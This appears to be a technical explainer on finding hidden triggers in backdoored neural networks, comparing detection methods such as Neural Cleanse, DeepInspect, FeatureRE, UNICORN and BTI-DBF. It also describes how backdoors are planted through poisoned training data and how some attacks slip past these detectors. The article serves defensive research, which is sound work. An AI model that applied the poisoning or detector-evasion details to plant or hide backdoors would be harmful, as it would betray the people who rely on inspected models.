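# Using generative models to find hidden triggers in neural networks

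## What is a hidden trigger, and why generate inputs to look for one?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input, the network behaves as its owner expects. Researchers have studied backdoors, also called trojans, since 2017, largely because so many organisations hire others to train their networks or download a trained model and adapt it. One way to inspect such a network is to feed it inputs that might activate a backdoor and watch the output. A generative model, which produces images or text, can create many more of these inputs than a person could by hand, and can adjust them to the network under inspection.

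In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a network that sorts pictures of traffic signs into 43 classes. They picked a class at random, stamped a white 4 × 4 pixel square on the bottom right corner of some training images, and relabeled those images as the chosen class. The trained network assigned 97.40% of stamped test images to that class, whatever sign they showed. It classified 96.51% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 96.83% for a network they trained the same way on clean data. In a test set of 12,630 images, that difference is about 40 images.

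Ordinary accuracy misses the backdoor because the test set contains no stamped images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one of the first such attacks around this blind spot. Their imagined customer keeps back some validation images and accepts the model if its accuracy on them is high enough, so the attacker only has to keep ordinary accuracy up. In their version a yellow square made the network read 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network. (They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.)

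More clean test images would not help find the trigger, and guessing is hopeless. A 4 × 4 colour patch has 48 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches is 116 digits long, even before counting where the patch could sit on the image. Many patches similar to the trigger would also work, but a tester still needs a way to steer the search towards them.

Some vocabulary is needed from here on. A training example that carries the trigger and the attacker's label is a poisoned input. The pattern that the attacker used, here the white square, is the planted trigger, and the output it should produce is the target class. The network under inspection is the suspect model; a clean model is a comparable one known to have no planted backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, measure the strength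 of a backdoor by its attack success rate, which amounts to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : y(x) \neq t,\ F(\tilde{x}) = t\}}{\#\{x : y(x) \neq t\}}$$

where $x$ is a test input, $y(x)$ its true class, $t$ the target class, $\tilde{x}$ the same input with the trigger added, and $F$ the model's prediction. Inputs that already belong to the target class stay out of the count. The exclusion matters most when there are few classes: in an accurate two-class classifier with balanced test data, counting them would credit a completely useless trigger with a success rate of about one half.

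### Working backwards from the model

Trigger inversion means reconstructing a trigger from the behaviour of a trained model. Wang and colleagues observed that making a clean model read every sign as "no entry" requires changing a good deal of each picture, whereas in a backdoored model, changing sixteen pixels can be enough, whatever the sign. So for each class, they looked for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class, then checked whether one class needed a suspiciously small change.

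They write the change as a stamp,

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\Delta$ is a pattern, a full grid of colours as large as the image. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position: at 0 the original pixel survives, at 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between have no meaning for a sticker on a sign, but they allow the search to proceed by small adjustments. The objective is

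$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \ \ell\big(y_t,\ f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $y_t$ is the class under examination, $f$ the suspect model's prediction function and $X$ a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ (cross-entropy in Wang and colleagues' experiments) is small when the model gives $y_t$ a high probability. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes a large mask. Gradient descent changes only $m$ and $\Delta$, not the suspect model's weights. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during optimization so that the model still classified more than 99% of clean images as $y_t$ once they were stamped.

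Running this search for each class gives one mask size per class. They took the median size and calculated the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the sizes typically are from the median, rescaled by 1.4826 to be comparable with a standard deviation. They then flagged any class whose mask was more than two of these units below the median. All six backdoored models in their main test scored above 3, and all the clean counterparts scored below 2. In the traffic-sign model, the recovered mask had a size of 14.71, against 16 for the planted square. The test was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class but also 23 wrong ones.

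Researchers still optimise masks and patterns directly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *InverTune* for CLIP, which matches images with text and so has no fixed list of classes to test one by one. They first guessed the target label by applying the same disruptive change to every image and seeing which label gained most.

The obvious alternative is to examine the weights without running the model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of work on both weight analysis and trigger inversion. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that weight analysis was fast and took little compute but was much less effective on large, complex architectures. They called trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the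 models grew.

### What a single optimised pattern leaves out

Search time grows with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the face recogniser, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor, and up to 17 days for larger face models. Stopping most searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. That is manageable, but the method requires a list of classes, which a system that writes free text doesn't have.

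Each run also returns only one candidate trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, a single run found one of them. Three rounds of searching and patching brought the success rate of all nine below 5%, but the triggers had the same shape and colour, which makes this close to the easiest case with several triggers.

The recovered trigger also doesn't have to look like the planted one. The objective is to find the smallest stamp that works, so the search discards every part of the planted trigger that the model does not need, and the model may never have learned the trigger's exact shape. In Trojan Square, a face recogniser whose attackers designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the planted square covered about 3,481 pixels. The recovered mask had a size of 311 and sat in a different part of the image. It was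 still an effective trigger (any pattern that sets off the target behaviour on most inputs), but an auditor searching incoming photographs for its shape would not have been looking for the pattern the attackers used.

### Three kinds of generator

A generator is a model that can output many masks and patterns instead of a single pair. Its outputs are candidate triggers until someone checks them.

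The method closest to Neural Cleanse trains a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into a pattern, against the suspect model. The auditor stamps the pattern on some inputs, runs them through the frozen suspect model, and updates the generator to bring the output closer to the target class. After training, each new set of random numbers should give another candidate trigger, and a generator that also takes a class label as input can cover all the classes in one training run. Sometimes the generator produces the same pattern for every random input, which leaves the auditor with a single candidate again.

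A pretrained diffusion model is an image generator already trained on a large collection of pictures to turn noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. The auditor can steer it without retraining it, adjusting the partly finished image at each step to raise the suspect model's score for the target class. The resulting image tends to look like a photograph, and it can differ from ordinary inputs in ways that a mask represents poorly, such as lighting or background.

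For text, the generator is a language model, which writes by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. Gradient descent on a mask cannot be applied directly to text, because there is no halfway point between two words. A language model can instead propose fluent phrases or whole prompts. The auditor runs these through the suspect model, keeps those that cause odd behaviour, and may train the language model further on them.

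The generator prior is what a pretrained generator tends to produce because of its own training, regardless of which model the auditor is examining. It is useful when it keeps the search away from meaningless static. It hinders the search when the planted trigger is a plain white square, which photographs rarely contain. It can also mislead the auditor, because a striking image may come more from the diffusion model's training pictures than from anything in the suspect model.

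### What the auditor wants and what the auditor has

An auditor may want to decide whether a backdoor exists, name its target, recover the trigger, or repair the model. Papers often report success at one of these in language that suggests the others, but a method can succeed at some and fail at others. On Trojan Square, the search by Wang and colleagues correctly flagged the model and named the right class, but it also wrongly flagged one other class and did not recover the planted square. The success of the repair depended on the technique. When they switched off the 30% of neurons in one late layer that the recovered pattern affected most, the recovered pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Briefly retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered pattern cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%, though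 retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.91%. Reese and colleagues still count complete removal as an unsolved problem.

Which methods an auditor can use depends on three resources.

Neural Cleanse needs clean, correctly labelled examples on which to stamp candidate triggers. Wang and colleagues found that half of the test set worked about as well as the training set. An auditor with no clean data has to generate the inputs as well as the trigger.

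An auditor with access to the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. Someone who can only query the model has to search by trial and error.

Finding a trigger is a different task when the poisoned training set is available, because the set contains the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates methods that identify corrupted training examples from methods that flag a corrupted model. People who download a model rarely get its training data, so the IARPA programme was limited to inspecting finished models.

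### Triggers that nobody planted

Suppose the auditor has clean data and the weights, and the search returns a small pattern that sends nearly everything to one class. A clean model can produce the same result. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

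The first condition keeps the change small, where $\|v\|_p$ is its size by some chosen measure and $\xi$ is the limit. The second requires the change to work on most images, where $\hat{k}$ is the classifier's label, $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the change may fail. With a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel, a single, almost invisible perturbation changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six standard networks was used.

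A universal adversarial perturbation only has to make labels wrong, while a trigger has to make them wrong in one particular way. In practice, the difference is smaller than these definitions suggest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, though they weren't designed to. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, then searched clean models for trigger-like patterns. In a standard image classifier, they found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that sent 93.82% of the validation images to one class. The planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a clean sentiment classifier, adding the single word "tomatoes" could change the predicted sentiment of 90% of test reviews. All 56 clean models they examined had at least one such weakness, with 315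 found in total.

Neural Cleanse is vulnerable to this. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, so its verdict depends on the unstated assumption that such patches are large in clean models and small in backdoored ones. *Universal Soldier* (2023), which proposes a similar detector, acknowledges that this assumption can fail. On simple handwritten digits, the planted trigger was a stronger signal than any natural feature of a class, but with traffic signs or larger datasets, a class's natural features may yield perturbations of about the same size as the trigger's.

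Replacing the mask with a generator does not remove the difficulty, because the score stays the same. A generator trained against the suspect model scores better whenever that model predicts the target class, and a universal perturbation causes that prediction as well as a planted trigger does. A diffusion model will mostly avoid patterns that look like static, but it can readily draw the natural shortcuts that Reese and colleagues describe, such as the grass that a classifier associates with cows. A language model can write "tomatoes". Finding many different candidates also doesn't show that many triggers were planted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five nearly unrelated perturbations for one clean network just by shuffling the order of the images.

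## How can a generator learn image triggers without seeing an example?

An image generator normally learns from examples. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The generator improves by producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Training a generator of triggers this way would require a collection of example triggers, which an auditor searching for hidden triggers doesn't have.

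A generator can learn image triggers without seeing an example if the frozen suspect model replaces the discriminator and its probability for the target class is used as the generator's score. All the information about the trigger comes from that model's responses.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) built DeepInspect, an early detector based on this idea. It generates substitute images, trains one generator for all classes, and then checks whether any class has a suspiciously small trigger. They call this setup a conditional GAN, though the discriminator is frozen, so the two networks don't compete.

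### Substitute images and three losses

DeepInspect is meant for an auditor with no clean images at all. Chen and colleagues make substitutes by model inversion. For each class $t$ they use gradient descent to find an image that minimises

$$c(x) = 1 - f(x;\,t) + \text{AuxInfo}(x)$$

where $f(x;\,t)$ is the probability that the suspect model gives to class $t$, and AuxInfo is an optional penalty for anything the auditor knows about how inputs should look. In their timing tests they recovered five images per class. The results need not resemble photographs, as long as the model assigns them to the right classes. Chen and colleagues don't discuss one oddity: the planted trigger also raises $f$ for the attacker's target class, so the substitute image for that class may contain part of it.

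*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes an alternative to inversion that also needs no data. The method starts from random images, even pure noise, and looks for a small masked change that strongly excites neurons near the end of the network. It then checks whether the change makes one class's score unusually high. The paper reports an average detection score of 0.99 without training a generator, where 1 means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. The advantage of a generator is that it supplies candidate triggers for every class.

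The generator $G(z,t)$ takes a random vector $z$ and a class $t$, and returns a pattern as large as the image. Chen and colleagues add this pattern to the image, whereas Neural Cleanse, the mask search of Wang and colleagues, replaces pixels. During training they pick the class at random, so that one network learns all of them. With $D$ for the suspect model, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{nll}\big(D(x + G(z,t)),\,t\big)\big]$$

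$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{mse}\big(D_{\text{prob}}(x + G(z,t)),\,1\big)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(0,\ \|G(z,t)\|_1 - \text{thres}\big)\big]$$

and the generator minimises $L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{pert}}$.

The first loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class $t$. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The last loss is the amount by which the sum of the absolute pixel changes exceeds a limit, so it is zero for small patterns. Chen and colleagues set the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the generated triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%.

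The middle loss is harder to interpret. It is meant to keep the altered image looking ordinary to the model, and it comes from standard GANs, where the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. A classifier has no such output, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which probability $D_{\text{prob}}$ refers to. They also report no experiment without this term, so it is unclear how much it contributes.

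Training the generator directly on large pictures took too much computation and was too unstable. The method therefore uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, trained on the substitute images. The generator produces codes, and the auto-encoder's rebuilding half turns them into pixels.

### The outlier test

Once every class has a trigger, DeepInspect, like Neural Cleanse, looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. It measures the typical spread of sizes using only the classes below the median, because an unusually large trigger is no sign of a backdoor. If $s_i$ is the size for class $i$ and $M$ is the median size, the score of a class below the median is

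$$d_i = \frac{M - s_i}{1.4826 \times \text{median}\{M - s_j : s_j < M\}}$$

and the test flags any class that scores above 2.

Suppose a model has ten classes with trigger sizes 12, 41, 43, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52 and 55. The median is 46.5. The five sizes below it are 34.5, 5.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5 away from it, and the median of these distances is 3.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives about 5.19. The class at 12 scores 34.5 / 5.19, or about 6.6, and the test flags it. The next smallest, at 41, scores only about 1.1.

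If the smallest value were 39 instead of 12, the median and the middle distance would stay the same, but the smallest class would score 7.5 / 5.19, or about 1.4, and the test would flag nothing. With these numbers, a class counts as an outlier only if it falls below about 36.

Several small triggers can keep one another from being flagged as outliers. If the attacker had three target classes, 41 and 43 in the first list might instead be 13 and 14. The median would still be 46.5, but the median distance from it in the lower half would be 32.5, which scales to about 48. The class at 12 would then score 0.7, so the model would pass despite having three obvious outliers.

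A flagged class may also have a trigger that nobody planted. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in all of their pictures in a clean face dataset.

### Results on five models

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The models were a handwritten-digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and two face recognisers with 2,622 classes each. The average score over ten runs was above 2 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The sample was small, though, and all the planted triggers were fixed squares or watermarks.

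Training a generator takes a fixed amount of time, so it saves time overall only when there are many classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on the digits and 1.2 times faster on the traffic signs. DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622, including the time for model inversion and the auto-encoder.

They also varied the size of the planted square on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse missed the 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 squares, and DeepInspect missed none. However, they ran Neural Cleanse on the same substitute images as DeepInspect, although it was never designed to use them. When they gave both methods real clean images, detection was comparable. The generator therefore seems to have done better in this test because poor images affect it less.

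In a harder test, they trained the digit classifier to assign each stamped image to a class chosen at random from a set. DeepInspect detected the backdoor when the set had three or five classes but missed it when the set had seven. Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases. With seven targets out of ten, the median class is probably a target itself, so DeepInspect's miss is unsurprising. Its success with five is odder, because a class is flagged only if its trigger size is almost three times as far below the median as that of the typical class in the lower half. At least one target must therefore have needed a much smaller trigger than most of the others.

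The generator can also help repair a model. Chen and colleagues stamped its triggers on some of the substitute images, kept the correct labels, and retrained the models on the full set. The planted trigger's success rate fell from above 97% to between 7.4% and 9.7%, or to about 3% when they used clean data. All five repaired models then scored below 2, and they concluded that the models were safe to deploy. That conclusion is generous, because the repair trained each model against the kind of trigger that the test is designed to detect, and more than 7 in 100 stamped images were still classified as the target.

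### Whether DeepInspect is a black-box method

The full title of *DeepInspect* calls it a black-box framework, and Chen and colleagues assume an auditor who knows only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores for each query. Their reason is that recovering triggers "does not need any information about model internals". But the generator learns by gradient descent, and if $\theta$ stands for its weights and $x' = x + G(z,t)$, its gradient is

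$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is the suspect model's own gradient, which an online service that returns only confidence scores doesn't supply.

An auditor could estimate the middle factor by changing one input value at a time and querying the model again. At every training step, that takes 784 extra queries for each 28 × 28 digit or 150,528 for each 224 × 224 colour picture. Estimates from random directions would need fewer queries but be noisier. Chen and colleagues describe neither method, and their model inversion also uses gradient descent. DeepInspect as they describe it is better called data-free. The software has to run gradients through the model's layers, although nobody has to study them.

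### One cutoff for thousands of classes

Chen and colleagues present the cutoff of 2 as a significance level of 0.05. In a normal distribution, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, counting both sides. Only the lower side matters here, so each clean class has about a 2.3% chance of a false flag, and a model with more classes is more likely to have at least one. The table gives the expected number of false flags if sizes were normal and independent, and the cutoff that would keep the chance of any false flag in the model at 5%. The last column gives the scores Chen and colleagues report for the backdoored models.

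| Model | Classes | Expected false flags at cutoff 2 | Cutoff for 5% risk per model | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 0.2 | 2.58 | 3.59 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 1 | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 23 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Faces, square | 2,622 | 60 | 4.12 | 6.91 |
| Faces, watermark | 2,622 | 60 | 4.12 | 6.68 |

A clean face recogniser should therefore produce about 60 false flags, but Chen and colleagues report none. The sizes cannot have been both normally distributed and independent, so 0.05 is not a real error rate. The cutoff of 2 was just a number that separated five backdoored models from five clean ones in their tests. The normal estimate is more accurate for Neural Cleanse's face recogniser with 1,283 classes, predicting about 29 false flags when there were 23. For a model with thousands of classes, an auditor would do better to set the cutoff by first running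 the test on comparable clean models. With the stricter cutoffs in the table, DeepInspect would still have caught four of its five backdoors and narrowly missed the fifth.

### Generators that look at the image first

DeepInspect's generator doesn't receive the picture that its pattern will alter, so each pattern has to work on all of them. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, give the generator a clean image $x$ and have it return a perturbation $G(x)$ for that image. Training minimises

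$$L = \|G(x)\|_2 + \alpha\,\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f(x + G(x))_i - f(x + G(x))_t,\ 0\Big)$$

averaged over the images, where $f(\cdot)_i$ is the suspect model's probability for class $i$. The second term drops to zero as soon as the target class has the highest probability. The weight $\alpha$ switches between 2 and ½ depending on which term is larger, so training alternates between pushing images into the target class and shrinking the changes. The method needs a small set of clean images and a separate training run for each possible target class.

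The generator can produce a different perturbation for every image, so similar perturbations across images suggest a planted trigger. Zhu and colleagues planted a trigger in a digit classifier, with "8" as the target. When they trained the generator to make the classifier output "8", its perturbations for a "2" and a "6" were nearly the same and resembled the planted trigger. When they trained it to produce "0" instead, the perturbations were very different. GangSweep measures this similarity in the model's internal features, where the perturbations for a planted target move images a long way and by similar amounts. The generator also recovered both triggers when two were planted together, while Neural Cleanse found one.

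Zhu and colleagues explain this by saying that a GAN learns the region of realistic images around the target class. But their setup has no discriminator trained on real images, only the frozen suspect model. There may be a simpler reason. One set of generator weights has to serve all the images, which favours a shared solution, while the methods they illustrate for comparison solve each image separately. (Neural Cleanse, which they group with those methods, does optimise one mask over many images.)

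An attacker can remove the clue by using a trigger that changes with the image. A warp moves each pixel slightly,

$$x'(p) = x(p + w(p))$$

where $p$ is a position in the image and $w(p)$ is a small shift. The shifts can be the same for every picture, but the change in pixel values depends on what the picture shows. A blank wall hardly changes, while a striped shirt changes a lot, so no fixed pattern $\Delta$ can reproduce the trigger. Photo filters cause the same difficulty. In other attacks, a second neural network draws a new trigger for each image.

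Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) measured how badly this affects DeepInspect in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. For each of four attacks, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. DeepInspect found all 20 models with a fixed patch, 11 with a warp, 6 with a photo filter and 4 with a trigger drawn separately for each image. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean models in each test.

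A more flexible generator can represent these triggers. The usual choice is a U-Net, an image-to-image network that compresses a picture and expands it again, with shortcuts that preserve detail. But a U-Net can also make changes that aren't triggers. If it is trained only to make the model output "truck", it could learn to draw a truck, which the model would then classify correctly. Limiting the change to each picture helps, but a small change can still be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. So three later methods add assumptions about what a backdoor does inside the model. All three split the suspect model at its last convolutional layer into a part $A$ that turns an image into features (a large set of neuron activations) and a part $B$ that turns features into a class.

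### FeatureRE: a few activations that always win

Wang, Mei and colleagues start from the observation that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture. They infer that it sets a small group of activations to particular values, and that those values decide the class regardless of the other activations. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a U-Net $F$ that alters images, together with a mask $r$ that selects the group:

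$$\min_{F,\,r}\ \ell\big(t,\ B((1-r)\cdot A(x) + r\cdot s)\big), \qquad s = \text{mean}_x\big[\,r\cdot A(F(x))\,\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(x)-x\| \le \tau_1,\quad \text{std}\big(r\cdot A(F(x))\big) \le \tau_2,\quad \|r\| \le \tau_3$$

The vector $s$ contains the average values of the selected activations after $F$ has altered the images. The loss is low when copying these values into the features of an unaltered image makes the network predict the target class. The constraints keep the altered image close to the original, keep the selected activations nearly the same across altered images, and limit the mask to 5% of the features. The pixel changes can therefore vary as long as they lead to the same few activations. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if, for any target class, the copied values produce that class more than 80% of the time.

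With ten clean images per class, Wang, Mei and colleagues' method classified 93% of models correctly on average. Among the CIFAR-10 models, it detected 18 of 20 with a warp trigger, 18 of 20 with a filter trigger and 19 of 20 with a trigger generated separately for each image. It wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. Accuracy dropped with fewer than ten images per class.

They then tried to break their own assumption by adding a term to the backdoor's training that mixes trigger features with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The change also lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.36%, against 94.34% for an ordinary backdoored model, and reduced the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. A customer who doesn't know what accuracy to expect might not notice the seven-point loss on clean images.

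### UNICORN: a patch in another space

Four of the five people behind FeatureRE went on to write *UNICORN*. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, treat every trigger as a patch, though not necessarily a patch of pixels. A filter or a warp might be a simple stamp once the image is in a suitable representation. They write the altered image as

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot\Delta\big)$$

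where $\phi$ converts the image into the other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ does nothing, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. Since the auditor doesn't know which representation the attacker used, two U-Nets, $P$ and $Q$, learn $\phi$ and its inverse while the search also adjusts the mask and pattern:

$$\min_{P,\,Q,\,m,\,\Delta,\,r}\ \ell\big(t,\ f(x')\big), \qquad x' = Q\big((1-m)\cdot P(x) + m\cdot\Delta\big)$$

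Four constraints limit the search. Converting an image to the new representation and back must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of that representation. The altered image must be close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity. Finally, the model should still predict the target class when a selected tenth of the features comes from an altered image and the rest from a different image, a constraint close to FeatureRE's assumption.

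UNICORN's triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60% on test images, across eight attacks and nine architectures. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, they succeeded 99.95% of the time against a warp backdoor and 99.33% against one whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels. Neural Cleanse's triggers succeeded 61.90% and 55.83% of the time, respectively. On another architecture, removing the constraint on features cut UNICORN's average from 94.25% to 64.56%.

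These success rates show that the recovered triggers work, but a trigger can work without being the planted one. A few worked better than the planted triggers, which Wang, Mei and colleagues find unsurprising because the search maximises success. They show pictures in which the recovered patch has the same colour as the planted patch and is in the same corner. For filters and warps, they say the method recovered the overall change, but the result may not be identical to the original.

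### BTI-DBF: finding the honest features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reverse the order. An auditor has no examples of the trigger but does have some clean images, which show which features the model needs for its legitimate work. Their method, BTI-DBF, first learns a mask $b$ over the features:

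$$\min_{b}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(y,\ B(b\cdot A(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\ B((1-b)\cdot A(x))\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct class of $x$. The model should classify clean images correctly from the features that $b$ keeps, and wrongly from the remainder. A U-Net $G$ then learns to alter images so that the kept features stay put and the remainder changes as much as possible:

$$\min_{G}\ \sum_{x}\Big[\big\|b\cdot\big(A(x)-A(G(x))\big)\big\| - \big\|(1-b)\cdot\big(A(x)-A(G(x))\big)\big\|\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \|x - G(x)\| \le \tau$$

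Neither formula contains a target class. The auditor runs the altered images through the suspect model and sees which class it predicts most often, so the auditor doesn't need to search class by class. On CIFAR-10, training took about 60 seconds, while UNICORN took more than 20 times as long.

To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, each with a different target class, and ran every method five times on each model. The table shows the percentage of those 50 runs that identified the right target, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

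| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended pattern | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Trigger added only to correctly labelled images | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Warp | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| Different trigger for each image | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| Fewer colour levels | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

FeatureRE's results here are hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it detected 19 of 20 models with a different trigger for each image. Part of the explanation may be that FeatureRE flags a model when any class passes the 80% threshold, so it can detect a model that has a trigger but identify the wrong class. If that happened often, though, we would expect more than one false alarm in 20 clean models. Xu and colleagues provided about 2,500 clean images, compared with 100 in the original test, so lack of data can't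 be the reason. Both groups got the best results with their own method, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gaps.

UNICORN's two results for the colour-level trigger are easier to reconcile. It can find a trigger that works 99.33% of the time for the right class and still name the right class in only 34% of runs if it also finds triggers that work nearly as well for other classes. The flexibility that lets a generator imitate a filter probably also helps it find these false triggers.

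The near-perfect results in BTI-DBF's column come only from backdoored models. In a clean model, some features will still be unnecessary for classifying the auditor's images, and the generator will learn to change them. Xu and colleagues designed the method to repair models and clean their inputs, and they don't address whether a model has a backdoor. An auditor would have to establish that another way before trusting the class that BTI-DBF identifies. Separating the features first does matter, though. When Xu and colleagues trained the generator without that step, it identified the right target in only 22% to 68% of runs, depending on the attack.

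To repair the models, Xu and colleagues retrained them on the altered images with correct labels, which brought the attack success rate below 10% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. After repair based on FeatureRE, a fixed patch still worked 35.42% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% of the time on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues also trained a backdoored model whose trigger features could classify clean images correctly, which should interfere with the first step. The repair still reduced that trigger's success rate to 0.78%.

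Successful repair doesn't prove that a method recovered the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that when the auditor knows the target class, retraining with randomly generated images in place of triggers brings the attack's success rate below 30%. Part of the benefit of retraining therefore comes from knowing the class.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Isolate Trigger* introduces an inversion method and argues for recovering triggers precisely. Some recent attacks hide the trigger among features of the original image, and an imprecise search tends to return those features instead of the trigger. The method's detection accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99 on six combinations of attack and dataset, including digits, traffic signs and faces.

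Sun and colleagues report that their mask-and-pattern search for CLIP usually converges within a few hundred steps. They say it can reconstruct even changes that cover the whole image. This fits poorly with Neural Cleanse's results on warps, although their search uses different losses and a different kind of model. *REFINE* (2025) abandons trigger inversion on the grounds that defences which clean suspicious inputs with a recovered trigger have intrinsic limitations.

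Reese and colleagues point out that trigger inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, which may not hold for complex or adaptive triggers. The feature-based methods FeatureRE and UNICORN share this limitation because both restrict how many features the trigger may use. Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion can also struggle when the attacker makes the trigger look like normal data.

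*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that a backdoor can have more than one trigger. In its account, the planted trigger moves images into a "backdoor region" of feature space, and any other transformation that moves them there is an alternative trigger. The search guides an image's features towards that region without specifying the transformation's appearance in advance. This is a natural extension of FeatureRE, which also lets the pixels vary as long as the features agree.

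A generator can also supply whole test images. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) looks for backdoors triggered by a meaningful part of the scene, so there may be no stamp or filter to recover. It inverts the suspect network through a generator, which restricts the kinds of image the search can produce, and uses the resulting images to compare models. Optimising the pixels directly gave worse detection at almost every setting tested.

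## What does a pretrained diffusion model add to the search?

The generators in DeepInspect, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF start with random weights, so at first they don't steer the search toward trigger-like images over static. A pretrained diffusion model has already learned how neighbouring pixels usually fit together, so it steers the search toward structured images over noise. In the main test, this made detection far more accurate than a plain pixel search did, though a better pixel search beat the diffusion method in half of the harder tests. There is much less evidence that the generated images show the planted trigger.

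### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to pictures and teach a network to identify the noise. The noisy version of a training picture $x_0$ at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, $T$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and the step number and predicts $\epsilon$. Training minimises the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, and the network can only do well at this by learning what pictures look like without noise.

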